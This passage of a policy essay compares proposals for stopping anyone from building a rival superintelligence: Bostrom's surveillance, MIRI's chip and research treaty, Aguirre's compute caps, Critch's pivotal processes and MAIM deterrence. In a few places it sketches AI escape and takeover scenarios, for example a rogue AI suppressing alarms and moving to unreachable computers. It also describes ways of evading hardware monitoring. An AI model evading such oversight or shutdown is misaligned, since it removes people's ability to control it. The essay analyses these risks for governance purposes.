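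The cost would depend heavily on false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer once a year, officers would have about 21 million recordings to check every day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 440,000 officers a day. If it wrongly flagged each wearer once a day, it would take 160 million.

A tag might not reveal that somebody was building a superintelligence. Bostrom points out that the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, since they could see everything people typed and had on their screens. But he also says that surveillance works only if officers can distinguish the forbidden activity from behaviour they don't want to prohibit. Making a bomb from glass and a battery might look odd, but writing code for an illegal AI project could look very much like writing code for a legal one. Because a tag monitors people, it could also miss a program that ran for months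 on a computer in a locked room.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom says his argument gives "a pro tanto reason" for strengthening surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. How strong the reason is depends on how likely his hypothesis is to be true. He does not judge the overall balance, so he is not calling for worldwide surveillance, though it is easy to read him that way.

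He says almost nothing about the downsides. He explains that this is partly because they are well known, and he doesn't want readers to conclude that they are weak. He mentions that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that people who believed everything they did was recorded might become more guarded and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

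In practice, he suggests it might be prudent to begin with partial measures. His examples, mostly from biotechnology, include background checks for certain laboratory staff, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. He thinks these would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

Bostrom argues that a society might need to build a surveillance system before it has a specific threat to use it on, because it might have only hours or days to act after a dangerous discovery. The system could stay mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designing the system so that several independent parties would have to consent before anyone could use it. A section below covers critics who object to giving anyone that much power.

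### Rare hardware or ordinary computers

In an endnote, Bostrom treats the race to build a superintelligence as a possible case of Type 2a. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. His main remedy for Type 2a is global governance, because the dangerous actors are states and other powerful organisations. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help much, and thinks it might make conflict between states worse. So, on his own classification, his argument doesn't show that an enforcer would have to watch everyone to prevent a superintelligence.

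The classification would change if small groups could build a superintelligence. The danger would then resemble "easy nukes", but many more people might want to take part, because only a few people want to blow up a city, while a group building a superintelligence might hope to cure diseases or get rich. These motives also weaken the case for surveillance, which Bostrom supports specifically for suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. People might not agree that building a superintelligence is such an act. Surveillance also wouldn't help much if the enforcer's own scientists built a superintelligence in the mistaken belief that it was safe, which would be Type 0.

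Whether small groups could build a superintelligence depends mainly on hardware. Bostrom writes that restricting materials fails when too many parts of the economy need them or when they are already everywhere by the time somebody discovers the dangerous use. Computers as a whole already meet both conditions, but large concentrations of advanced chips meet neither. Turchin and colleagues looked for a scarce input that a global authority could control and found that chip factories were the scarcest. They counted about 200 in 2019, compared with thousands of large data centres, supercomputers and similar facilities. They warned that closing the factories might come too late because enough graphics cards might already exist, but judged that home computers without a network connection probably couldn't support advanced AI.

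If that judgement is still right, an enforcer can concentrate on factories, data centres and people who buy chips in bulk, and can monitor connections between smaller machines, without making anyone wear a camera. If an ordinary computer is enough, chips are like the glass in Bostrom's story. Schools, hospitals and shops can't do without computers, so the enforcer has to know what each computer is doing. It might start with monitoring software in new machines, but people could keep old ones, and finding those would mean searching homes or watching their owners. In the wide middle range, where a rival needs, say, a few hundred chips, an enforcer could look for collections of that size, which are uncommon even though chips are common.

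Because the amount of hardware needed to build a superintelligence falls over time, an enforcer could reach the point of having to watch everyone without any new discovery to alert it. Bostrom's argument about timing gives anyone who expects this a reason to build the surveillance system early and accept the risk that it will be misused. The alternative is to slow the fall in hardware requirements by restricting the research behind it, as the draft treaty would.

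## The view that controlling chips and research would be enough

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would restrict both that research and chips. Its fifteen articles are the most detailed published list of what an enforcer would have to watch, deny and do. Human governments would enforce it with inspectors, police, intelligence agencies and, if necessary, armed forces. Nobody, including the enforcers, could build a superintelligence while the agreement lasted, so there would be no gatekeeper.

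The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system fits that definition, so inspectors would go by how much compute and which methods a developer used. They would treat any unauthorised work above the limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

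### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. Both would have to agree before the council acted, and either could veto its technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them.

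An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposes a council of fifteen countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, which decides most matters by majority. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because an agreement is easier to change quickly when fewer countries have to consent. With a small council, however, most of the world would have no vote on the limits it lived under.

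### Limits on training

Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its data, and estimate how much compute the run would use. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if they were worried. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

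By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have been published for anyone to download, so governments couldn't recall them. People could keep using them, but nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to one. AI companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train larger successors.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. They therefore propose a compute limit, set below the level at which they expect danger, and say their numbers are guesses. Officials could also allow larger runs for purposes they thought safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Someone would then have to judge whether a large medical model was also becoming generally capable, and a fixed limit is supposed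 to avoid that kind of judgement.

### Moving the chips into monitored buildings

Any group of AI chips with more processing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a group of that size to the computers of a well-funded university laboratory. Very few individuals own that many. To stop people from splitting up a larger group, officials would count chips as one group if they were in one place, had fast connections to each other or worked on the same job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit.

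Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre would usually stay where it was and accept monitoring. A university with 50 chips might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified that they had been destroyed.

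Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly because of how long that many chips would take to break the training rules. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in ordinary AI work, so 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. The table shows the same calculation for groups of other sizes, and the date by which Scher and colleagues would want authorities to have found and registered every group of each size.

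| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | about 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | never |

These dates don't quite fit the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to collect every group of more than 16 chips. Under the slower schedule, somebody with 99 hidden chips could finish about six illegal runs of 10²⁴ FLOP within the two years. These probably wouldn't be dangerous with present methods, because each would be a quarter the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1. The greater risk is that owners of several small groups could train one model together over the internet. The agreement bans research on how to do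 this well.

### What inspectors would do there

Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously with cameras and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some jobs to check that the operator had described them honestly. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables between chips, which would let a data centre run models but make it very hard to train them.

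Scher and colleagues would require operators, even of military data centres, to switch off their chips if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing. This puts the burden of proof on the owner. The researchers would let inspectors use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but admit that other countries might think this unfair.

The American government already inspects some private businesses continuously. Regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. But those inspectors don't see customers' private information, and AI companies' computers hold a lot of it. Inspectors would see little of that information if they checked only whether chips were training a model, but much more if they checked what a model was doing for its users.

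Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could mostly avoid checking what people asked AI systems to do, because the systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much towards building a superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. If current models can do useful AI research, inspectors would need to make those checks, and the agreement would be much more intrusive than its drafters intended.

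### Why chips are a usable control point

People can copy software for almost nothing and send it anywhere. In "How to not build AGI", from *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

Few companies make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors used in those chips, most of them probably in two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines those plants need to print extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips also need. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore follow nearly every new chip from the factory to a data centre.

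China is trying to build its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. In a post about countries that do not join, MIRI expects that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make chips as good as the best ones. If China stayed out, the chip controls would be much weaker.

China claims Taiwan, so Taiwan could hardly sign the agreement as a separate state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

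The agreement is stricter about the machines that make chips than about chips. Members could usually buy chips from each other, with officials recording each sale, but members would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell the machines. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a country that acquired a factory and then left the agreement could make new chips for a long time.

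The controls would also affect some ordinary technology. Members would need permission to sell countries outside the agreement any chip made with a "28-nanometre" or more advanced process, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. Officials might approve nearly all of these sales, but people in those countries would still depend on that approval for much of modern electronics.

Controlling the factories also does nothing about chips that people already have. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower number would be enough for 100 groups of 1,000 chips, each of which could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 12 days.

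### Restricting research

To keep compute requirements from falling, the agreement would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Scientists could still use AI to design drugs or study the climate.

If Anyone Builds It would restrict more, including any improvement in the abilities or efficiency of the most advanced models and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later version covers only work that would bring people materially closer to a superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The narrower restriction is better for scientists in neighbouring fields, but it leaves more to officials, who would have to judge how close each new idea might bring people to a superintelligence and could later change what is restricted.

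Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled.

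How many people this would affect depends on where officials drew the line. Scher and colleagues give several estimates:

- hundreds of people who are critical to building the most advanced models;
- about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies;
- about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences;
- about a million employees of the main chip companies;
- millions or tens of millions with at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

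They think states would need to monitor the first two groups closely and perhaps some of the third. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on something close to them, track where these researchers were employed, and place auditors in some organisations. For chips, they suggest monitoring companies rather than their employees, since a few people could not build a chip factory alone.

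These controls would work best against a large project that hired well-known experts. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing. Such a group might also include nobody officials were tracking.

Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to be severe enough to deter people. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states consider treating a deliberate attempt to build a superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Countries would also use rewards. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other governments.

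### Duties that follow people abroad

A researcher who disliked these rules might move to a country that had not joined. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so even a handful of emigrants could greatly help such a country. The agreement binds governments, but MIRI says its rules should apply to their citizens and companies everywhere. An American who taught banned methods in a non-member country would break the law and could face arrest.

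MIRI would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile countries, as the American government already does for employees of some research offices. It would offer former AI developers funded jobs in safer research, which would make them more expensive for other countries to hire. People who reported violations could get asylum for themselves and their families.

The treaty draft in If Anyone Builds It allows officials to monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment. The later agreement mentions only employment. But a government that wants to stop someone from moving abroad to do banned work will need to know when they travel, so leaving out "whereabouts" might make little difference.

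### Inspections at 24 hours' notice

If there was credible information about a secret project, a member could ask for a "challenge inspection" of the site. Once the council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

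The main weakness is that the council would have to approve inspections unanimously. China and the United States, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence in secret, could each veto inspections on their own soil. In the earlier draft, a majority of the fifteen council members could order an inspection.

Each of the two powers would also use its own spies and satellites, and would receive everything the agreement's technical staff learned. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government would have to decide how to respond without seeing inside the building.

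### From sanctions to destroying a data centre

Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, or planned to start very soon, could act to stop it. Except in an emergency, it would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy its facilities with military force.

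The country taking action would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the operation only after it had begun. If the United States or China had carried it out, that country could presumably veto any finding against itself.

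Scher and colleagues give examples of past interventions, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built them, faced sanctions and kept its programme. These cases give little reason to expect that anyone would bomb a data centre in Russia, China or the United States, where an attack might start a nuclear war.

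MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a defensive military alliance is in some respects a better comparison than a nonproliferation treaty, and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison would fit if governments feared a superintelligence as much as those allies feared their enemy. Less fearful governments would have less reason to risk a war over another country's data centre.

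### Countries that stay out or leave

Countries outside the agreement would not be able to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though members might stop this too. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from these countries, so that their companies could not undercut those that followed the rules. Countries that joined would get access to members' computers, and poorer ones would get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs covered.

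A country's existing supply of chips would shrink as they broke down or became obsolete. But MIRI accepts that a pause without worldwide coverage can't eliminate the risk, and that careful countries would slow down while reckless ones continued. Over many years, a country with few chips might also find algorithms good enough to make up for the shortage. An enforcer that could not allow even one rival superintelligence would have to do better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

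A member could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it left, other countries could still enforce the agreement's ban by attacking any project there that aimed at a superintelligence.

These terms would be hard to impose on the United States or China, which would have their own armies, chips and scientists. Scher and colleagues mention that the two countries could install switches in each other's data centres so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. They left this out of the draft, so each power would mainly have to rely on the other's fear of a new race.

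### What could defeat the plan

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement did not have enough political support when they wrote it. They also accept that it would give up some benefits of better AI and might expose commercial and military secrets. They think it carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but less than continuing the race would.

They believed that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Scher and colleagues made the same claim in a version published in conference proceedings in July 2026. But the limits become less effective with every year of delay, as compute requirements fall. Officials could lower the limits in response, which would bring smaller groups of chips and more people under monitoring.

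Delay would also let more chips spread around the world, and might allow someone to train a dangerous model before the agreement began. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well.

A sudden improvement in algorithms might come without the warning that gradual progress would give, and a new kind of AI might need so little hardware that the chip rules became irrelevant. Scher and colleagues see early signs of a related problem in "reasoning" models, which become more capable by using more compute when people run them. The plan therefore depends heavily on the research ban, the part that inspectors would find hardest to verify.

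If the ban seemed to be failing, members might abandon it. A government that suspected a secret project elsewhere would have to choose between trusting the agreement and building a superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues recognise this possibility and propose making inspections good enough that governments seldom have such suspicions.

### Aguirre's looser caps

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes capping the total compute behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, which is a thousand times the limit in the MIRI agreement and more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. He would also cap a system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s working together. Companies would have to report any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

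Even with a limit on training, a trained model given enough chips can think much faster than a person. Aguirre hopes that the speed limit would help prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doesn't expect the caps to stop AI that matches humans, so for that he relies on the law, with the heaviest liability for systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own. Companies would then have good reason not to build such a system unless they could show it was safe. But a lawsuit is of little use after a catastrophe, and Aguirre says that regulation must eventually take over from liability.

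Aguirre argues that his plan would not require "privacy-shattering surveillance", because only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate. Chips can contain security features that, for example, let them connect only to approved partners or require a new licence after a certain number of operations. A regulator could turn off a model by refusing to renew the licence. By default, the chip's seller would control these features, but several governments could share control so that none could act alone.

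He thinks existing chips can support a first version of this. Scher and colleagues doubt that current security would withstand a determined government and expect ideal versions to take another two to five years, so they would start with on-site inspectors. Both could be right, since security that stops a company from cheating might not stop the Chinese or American military.

Aguirre admits that cheaper chips and better algorithms would gradually make his caps less useful. Unlike the MIRI agreement, his plan does not try to slow this progress with a general ban on research. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years 10²⁴ FLOP would do what 10²⁷ does now. He concedes that people would object to the plan on privacy grounds, and that within a country it would look a lot like nationalising computing. He still thinks it would be much safer than a government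 taking over the most powerful AI.

### What exists already

Existing law covers only small parts of either plan. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to dozens of countries. These controls limit who can buy chips but not what buyers do with them. Scher and colleagues treat chip location checks as something governments still need to develop, and say current chips lack the necessary tracking software.

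A 2023 American executive order required companies to report very large models, but according to Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, the government has since rescinded it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others. Aguirre says the Act doesn't prevent anyone from developing a superintelligence, exempts military AI and is hard to enforce against American companies.

Diplomacy has also begun, though so far it consists mainly of talks and promises. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. The same month, the Associated Press reported that leading American technology companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

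MIRI's gradual path to its agreement starts with steps of this sort. The two governments would make joint promises and begin tracking chips in their own countries. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other before large training runs, before negotiating limits that each could check. Governments would still have to complete most of this path, and the chip and research controls come at its end.

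### What a superintelligent enforcer could leave out

Many of these rules exist only because the United States and China don't trust each other. If both trusted a gatekeeper, they wouldn't need paired inspectors, vetoes or two separate intelligence efforts. But each would first want proof that the other hadn't designed the gatekeeper to favour one side, and checking this might be harder than counting chips.

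A gatekeeper that could predict what a model would be able to do might also use those predictions in place of the fixed training limits and the list of approved techniques. It might not need to gather chips into special buildings if it could monitor them where they were.

The research ban would be harder to give up, because without it the gatekeeper would have to watch smaller and smaller computers.

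A regime that controlled only chips and research would still need to know where enough computing power existed to build a rival, including in countries that refused to take part. It would also need a way to stop a project inside a nuclear-armed state without starting a war, and it could not let any country withdraw from the ban.

Building the gatekeeper would require an exception to the agreement's basic rule, since its makers would almost certainly need far more than 10²⁴ FLOP and much of the banned research. Someone would then have to guard the computers it ran on and the methods used to make it. A thief who copied the gatekeeper and changed its goal would have a rival superintelligence without training one.

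## The view that no single power should prevent all rivals

Tegmark's gatekeeper would hold a power nobody else could match, and so would the two governments running the MIRI agreement if they acted together. Critch and others think giving any one company, state or machine the job of preventing rivals is more dangerous than dividing it up. Some of them accept that somebody must do that job, while others think better defences would let people live with the risk from rivals.

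### What the plan does to the planner

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, that preventing any other advanced AI from appearing "takes a lot of power". In the same passage, Yudkowsky writes that nothing able to do it is weak enough to be safe for that reason alone, and that people would need a powerful AI to do something like burning all GPUs. Critch concludes that no single institution should try to prevent all other advanced AI.

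Most of his objections concern what would happen before the powerful AI existed. A company that planned a pivotal act would need years to prepare, and its employees would leave and talk. Competitors would learn that it was willing to break into their systems or destroy their hardware. They would have a strong reason to finish first, perhaps with a pivotal act of their own, and to spend less time on safety.

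The plan would also require the company to recruit people willing to violate property law and national borders for the greater good. Critch says a chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company. As the staff grew, colleagues who questioned the plan might look like traitors. Once the AI worked, a team that had prepared for years would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, even if some members doubted it was safe.

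These are predictions about how people in organisations behave, and Critch doesn't support them with cases. Writing in 2022, he thought no successful AI company was planning its own pivotal act. A company might avoid frightening its competitors by keeping such a plan secret, but then nobody outside could check its judgement.

### A shared process

Critch agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that some project will probably build something unsafe if the world lets them all continue. But he denies that the first careful developer must therefore stop the others itself. That developer would probably build weaker systems with surprising abilities before it had a very powerful AI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed such systems were possible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

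He even thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that don't harm people, but he objects to AI companies planning to use them. In what he calls a "pivotal process", several states and companies would each do part of the work. One might design the devices while others installed them in their own territory. He thinks this would be safer partly because the world would change piece by piece instead of all at once.

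The main objection is that governments may never do it. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the earlier of Critch's two essays, one commenter points to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. People understand plagues, and banning the research would cost little compared with banning advanced AI, but the world has not banned it. The commenter thinks a single actor would be much more likely to succeed. Critch objects that this ignores the harm the intention itself does, since nobody could prepare such an act without alarming others. The commenter replies that, even allowing for how others would react, a single actor's chances would still be several orders of magnitude better.

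Neither of them gives figures for these chances, and the consequences of failure matter too. If negotiations fail, governments can try again. A company that tries to shut down its competitors and fails will leave them frightened and in a hurry, with good reason to attack it first.

Dividing up the work also wouldn't make the enforcement mild. Software scanning every network for rogue AI would have to read many kinds of data and accept frequent updates, and a commenter on Critch's second essay doubts that anyone could secure it against a superhuman hacker. A rogue AI might suppress the alarm until it had moved to computers the pulses couldn't reach. Another commenter suspects that the pulse devices would have to be explosive warheads. A false alarm would then mean firing something like a missile, possibly into China or Russia.

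If each country controlled the devices on its own territory, no government would have to fire into another country's territory. But each country could then protect its own project by leaving its devices switched off. A shared process can work against companies, small groups, and states that want to be stopped, but it needs some further threat to work against a powerful state that doesn't want to be stopped.

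### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage each other's attempts to dominate the world through AI, and argue that the fear of sabotage could keep any of them from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts with one state trying to get a monopoly on superintelligence. A US congressional commission has suggested a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine this programme in a desert compound that satellites could easily see, where a large fraction of the top researchers would necessarily be Chinese citizens. The AI might kill everyone in China if the Americans lost control of it, and China would be at their mercy if they didn't. China would therefore have good reason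 to attack before the project was finished.

An attacker would have many options short of war. Spies could exploit a flaw in a company's phones or chat software to read its messages. Hackers could quietly degrade a training run, and the developers might not notice, since training often goes wrong anyway. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre itself. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

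Protecting a project against all this would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long. The cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage the site during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM is already the default, but that states would have to work to keep it stable. States would tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. They could also accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether the site was following the rules. The standoff is meant to buy time for states to agree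 on a safer way forward, not to last for decades.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear deterrence works even if a state is surprised, because its submarines can retaliate after an attack. A state that failed to notice a rival's superintelligence until it was working might have no effective threat left. Sabotage has to happen beforehand, so MAIM depends more than nuclear deterrence on good intelligence about rivals. The time to act could also be short. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, and calculate that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year.

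The punishment is also much milder. A state that starts a nuclear war expects to lose its cities, but a state whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project. Suppose the project costs $500 billion and the government thinks a monopoly would be worth $50 trillion. If failure costs nothing beyond the project, trying makes sense if the chance of success is above 1%. If failure also causes $50 trillion of damage to the country, the chance has to be above about 50%. So much of the deterrence may come from the threat to attack other targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues place at the top of the escalation ladder and which is also the threat most likely to start a war.

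The figures don't include the possibility that the AI would destroy its makers. A government that took this risk seriously would need less deterring. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of its AI to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

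States would also have to agree on what to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare chips that run customer chatbots, but the same chips can do the research that leads to a superintelligence. A government that couldn't tell the two uses apart would have to attack harmless data centres or risk missing a dangerous one. MIRI's inspectors would face the same problem, though spies would usually have less access.

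Hendrycks and colleagues criticise a voluntary moratorium as toothless because states could not verify it and nobody would enforce it. The MIRI agreement addresses part of this criticism by providing for inspections and force. Like MAIM, it relies on the threat of attacking data centres. MAIM could start without a treaty and would allow states to keep improving their AI as long as others did not feel threatened. The MIRI agreement would freeze progress at a lower level, but the limit would be clear to everyone.

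MAIM would still leave everyone else subject to control. It relies on a few governments behaving rationally, so they must keep advanced chips away from terrorists and what Hendrycks and colleagues call small pariah states. They propose a licence for each sale, officers to check that chips are where their owners say, and chips that can detect when they cross a border without permission. People in a country too weak to sabotage anyone would live under restrictions set by others, as they would under the treaty. The superpowers would restrain each other, though they might also agree to dominate everyone else together.

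### Building defences instead

A different response is to make dangerous technology less harmful. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a similar idea called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sees considerable overlap between the two ideas. He notes that Buterin puts more emphasis on using markets to achieve these aims, but that neither has worked out how to do so.

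Protection often benefits people who don't pay for it. If a company makes everyone a little safer from engineered viruses, it can't charge most of the people it protects, so it will do too little of this work. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their systems cause, including harm from models they give away. He compares this to a carbon tax, but points out that future harms are harder to tax than present ones, and that the same models may also do a lot of good.

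Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, goes further and argues that faster technological progress in all fields can make the world safer. He points out that a later invention can neutralise one of the black balls in Bostrom's urn, the inventions that destroy civilisation by default. Cheap, effective vaccines or better protective equipment could do this for an engineered pathogen. If every black ball has such an antidote, the danger comes from drawing a black ball before its antidote.

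In that case, drawing several balls at once helps, because a black ball and its antidote may come out together. The gain is modest unless people draw very many at once. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. This falls to about 45% if they draw ten at a time, and to about 25% if they draw 50 at a time.

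Faster research can help if people can survive for a while after drawing a black ball. Suppose a vaccine arrives ten years after a new pathogen, and each year there is a 5% chance that somebody releases the pathogen. The risk of a release before the vaccine arrives is about 40%. If research goes twice as fast and the vaccine arrives in five years, the risk falls to about 23%. But if the same progress helps attackers as much, so that the yearly chance doubles to 10%, the risk is about 41%. Tabarrok's argument therefore works only if progress speeds up protection more than attack.

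This view also requires people to deploy defenses, not just discover them. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. The world could therefore remain exposed for years even if a weapon and the defense against it were invented on the same day.

Tabarrok has a better case against governments choosing which technologies to slow. His example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make both nuclear power and nuclear weapons cheaper. If the United States or the United Nations banned it, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey and North Korea probably would not, so the ban would mostly stop the peaceful uses. A ban on AI research could similarly stop careful researchers while less careful ones continued elsewhere, unless its enforcers also controlled the chips those researchers needed.

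### Critics who fear the remedy

Tabarrok thinks that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He sometimes writes as if Bostrom had recommended such a state outright, though Bostrom offered only a limited argument for it, as one consideration among others. But Tabarrok's main point doesn't depend on that reading. A government able to prevent every disaster might not do so, and nobody would be strong enough to force it to. People who wanted to do great harm would also have a reason to seek jobs inside the system.

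The astronomer Milan Ćirković worries that surveillance would create some of the people it was meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he names this after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie's father is beaten to death during China's Cultural Revolution. After years of persecution, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. More policing could then produce more of them, which would seem to justify still more policing.

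A novel can't show how large this effect is, and even a large one might not defeat the case for surveillance. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers but stopped 90% of them, only a fifth as many as before would get through. The effect could be worse for an enforcer whose purpose is to prevent rivals, because building a rival would be an obvious way to overthrow it. Even opponents who had no wish to destroy anything would have a motive to build one.

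Ćirković would rather reduce the danger at its source. Bostrom treats invention as largely random, but Ćirković thinks researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He compares this to a mechanic finding the fault in a car without knowing every detail of its parts. The comparison makes the task seem easier than it is, because a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed and that has broken down many times before. Ćirković accepts that a complete map is a long way off, and that in an unlucky world something like Bostrom's surveillance system might be necessary.

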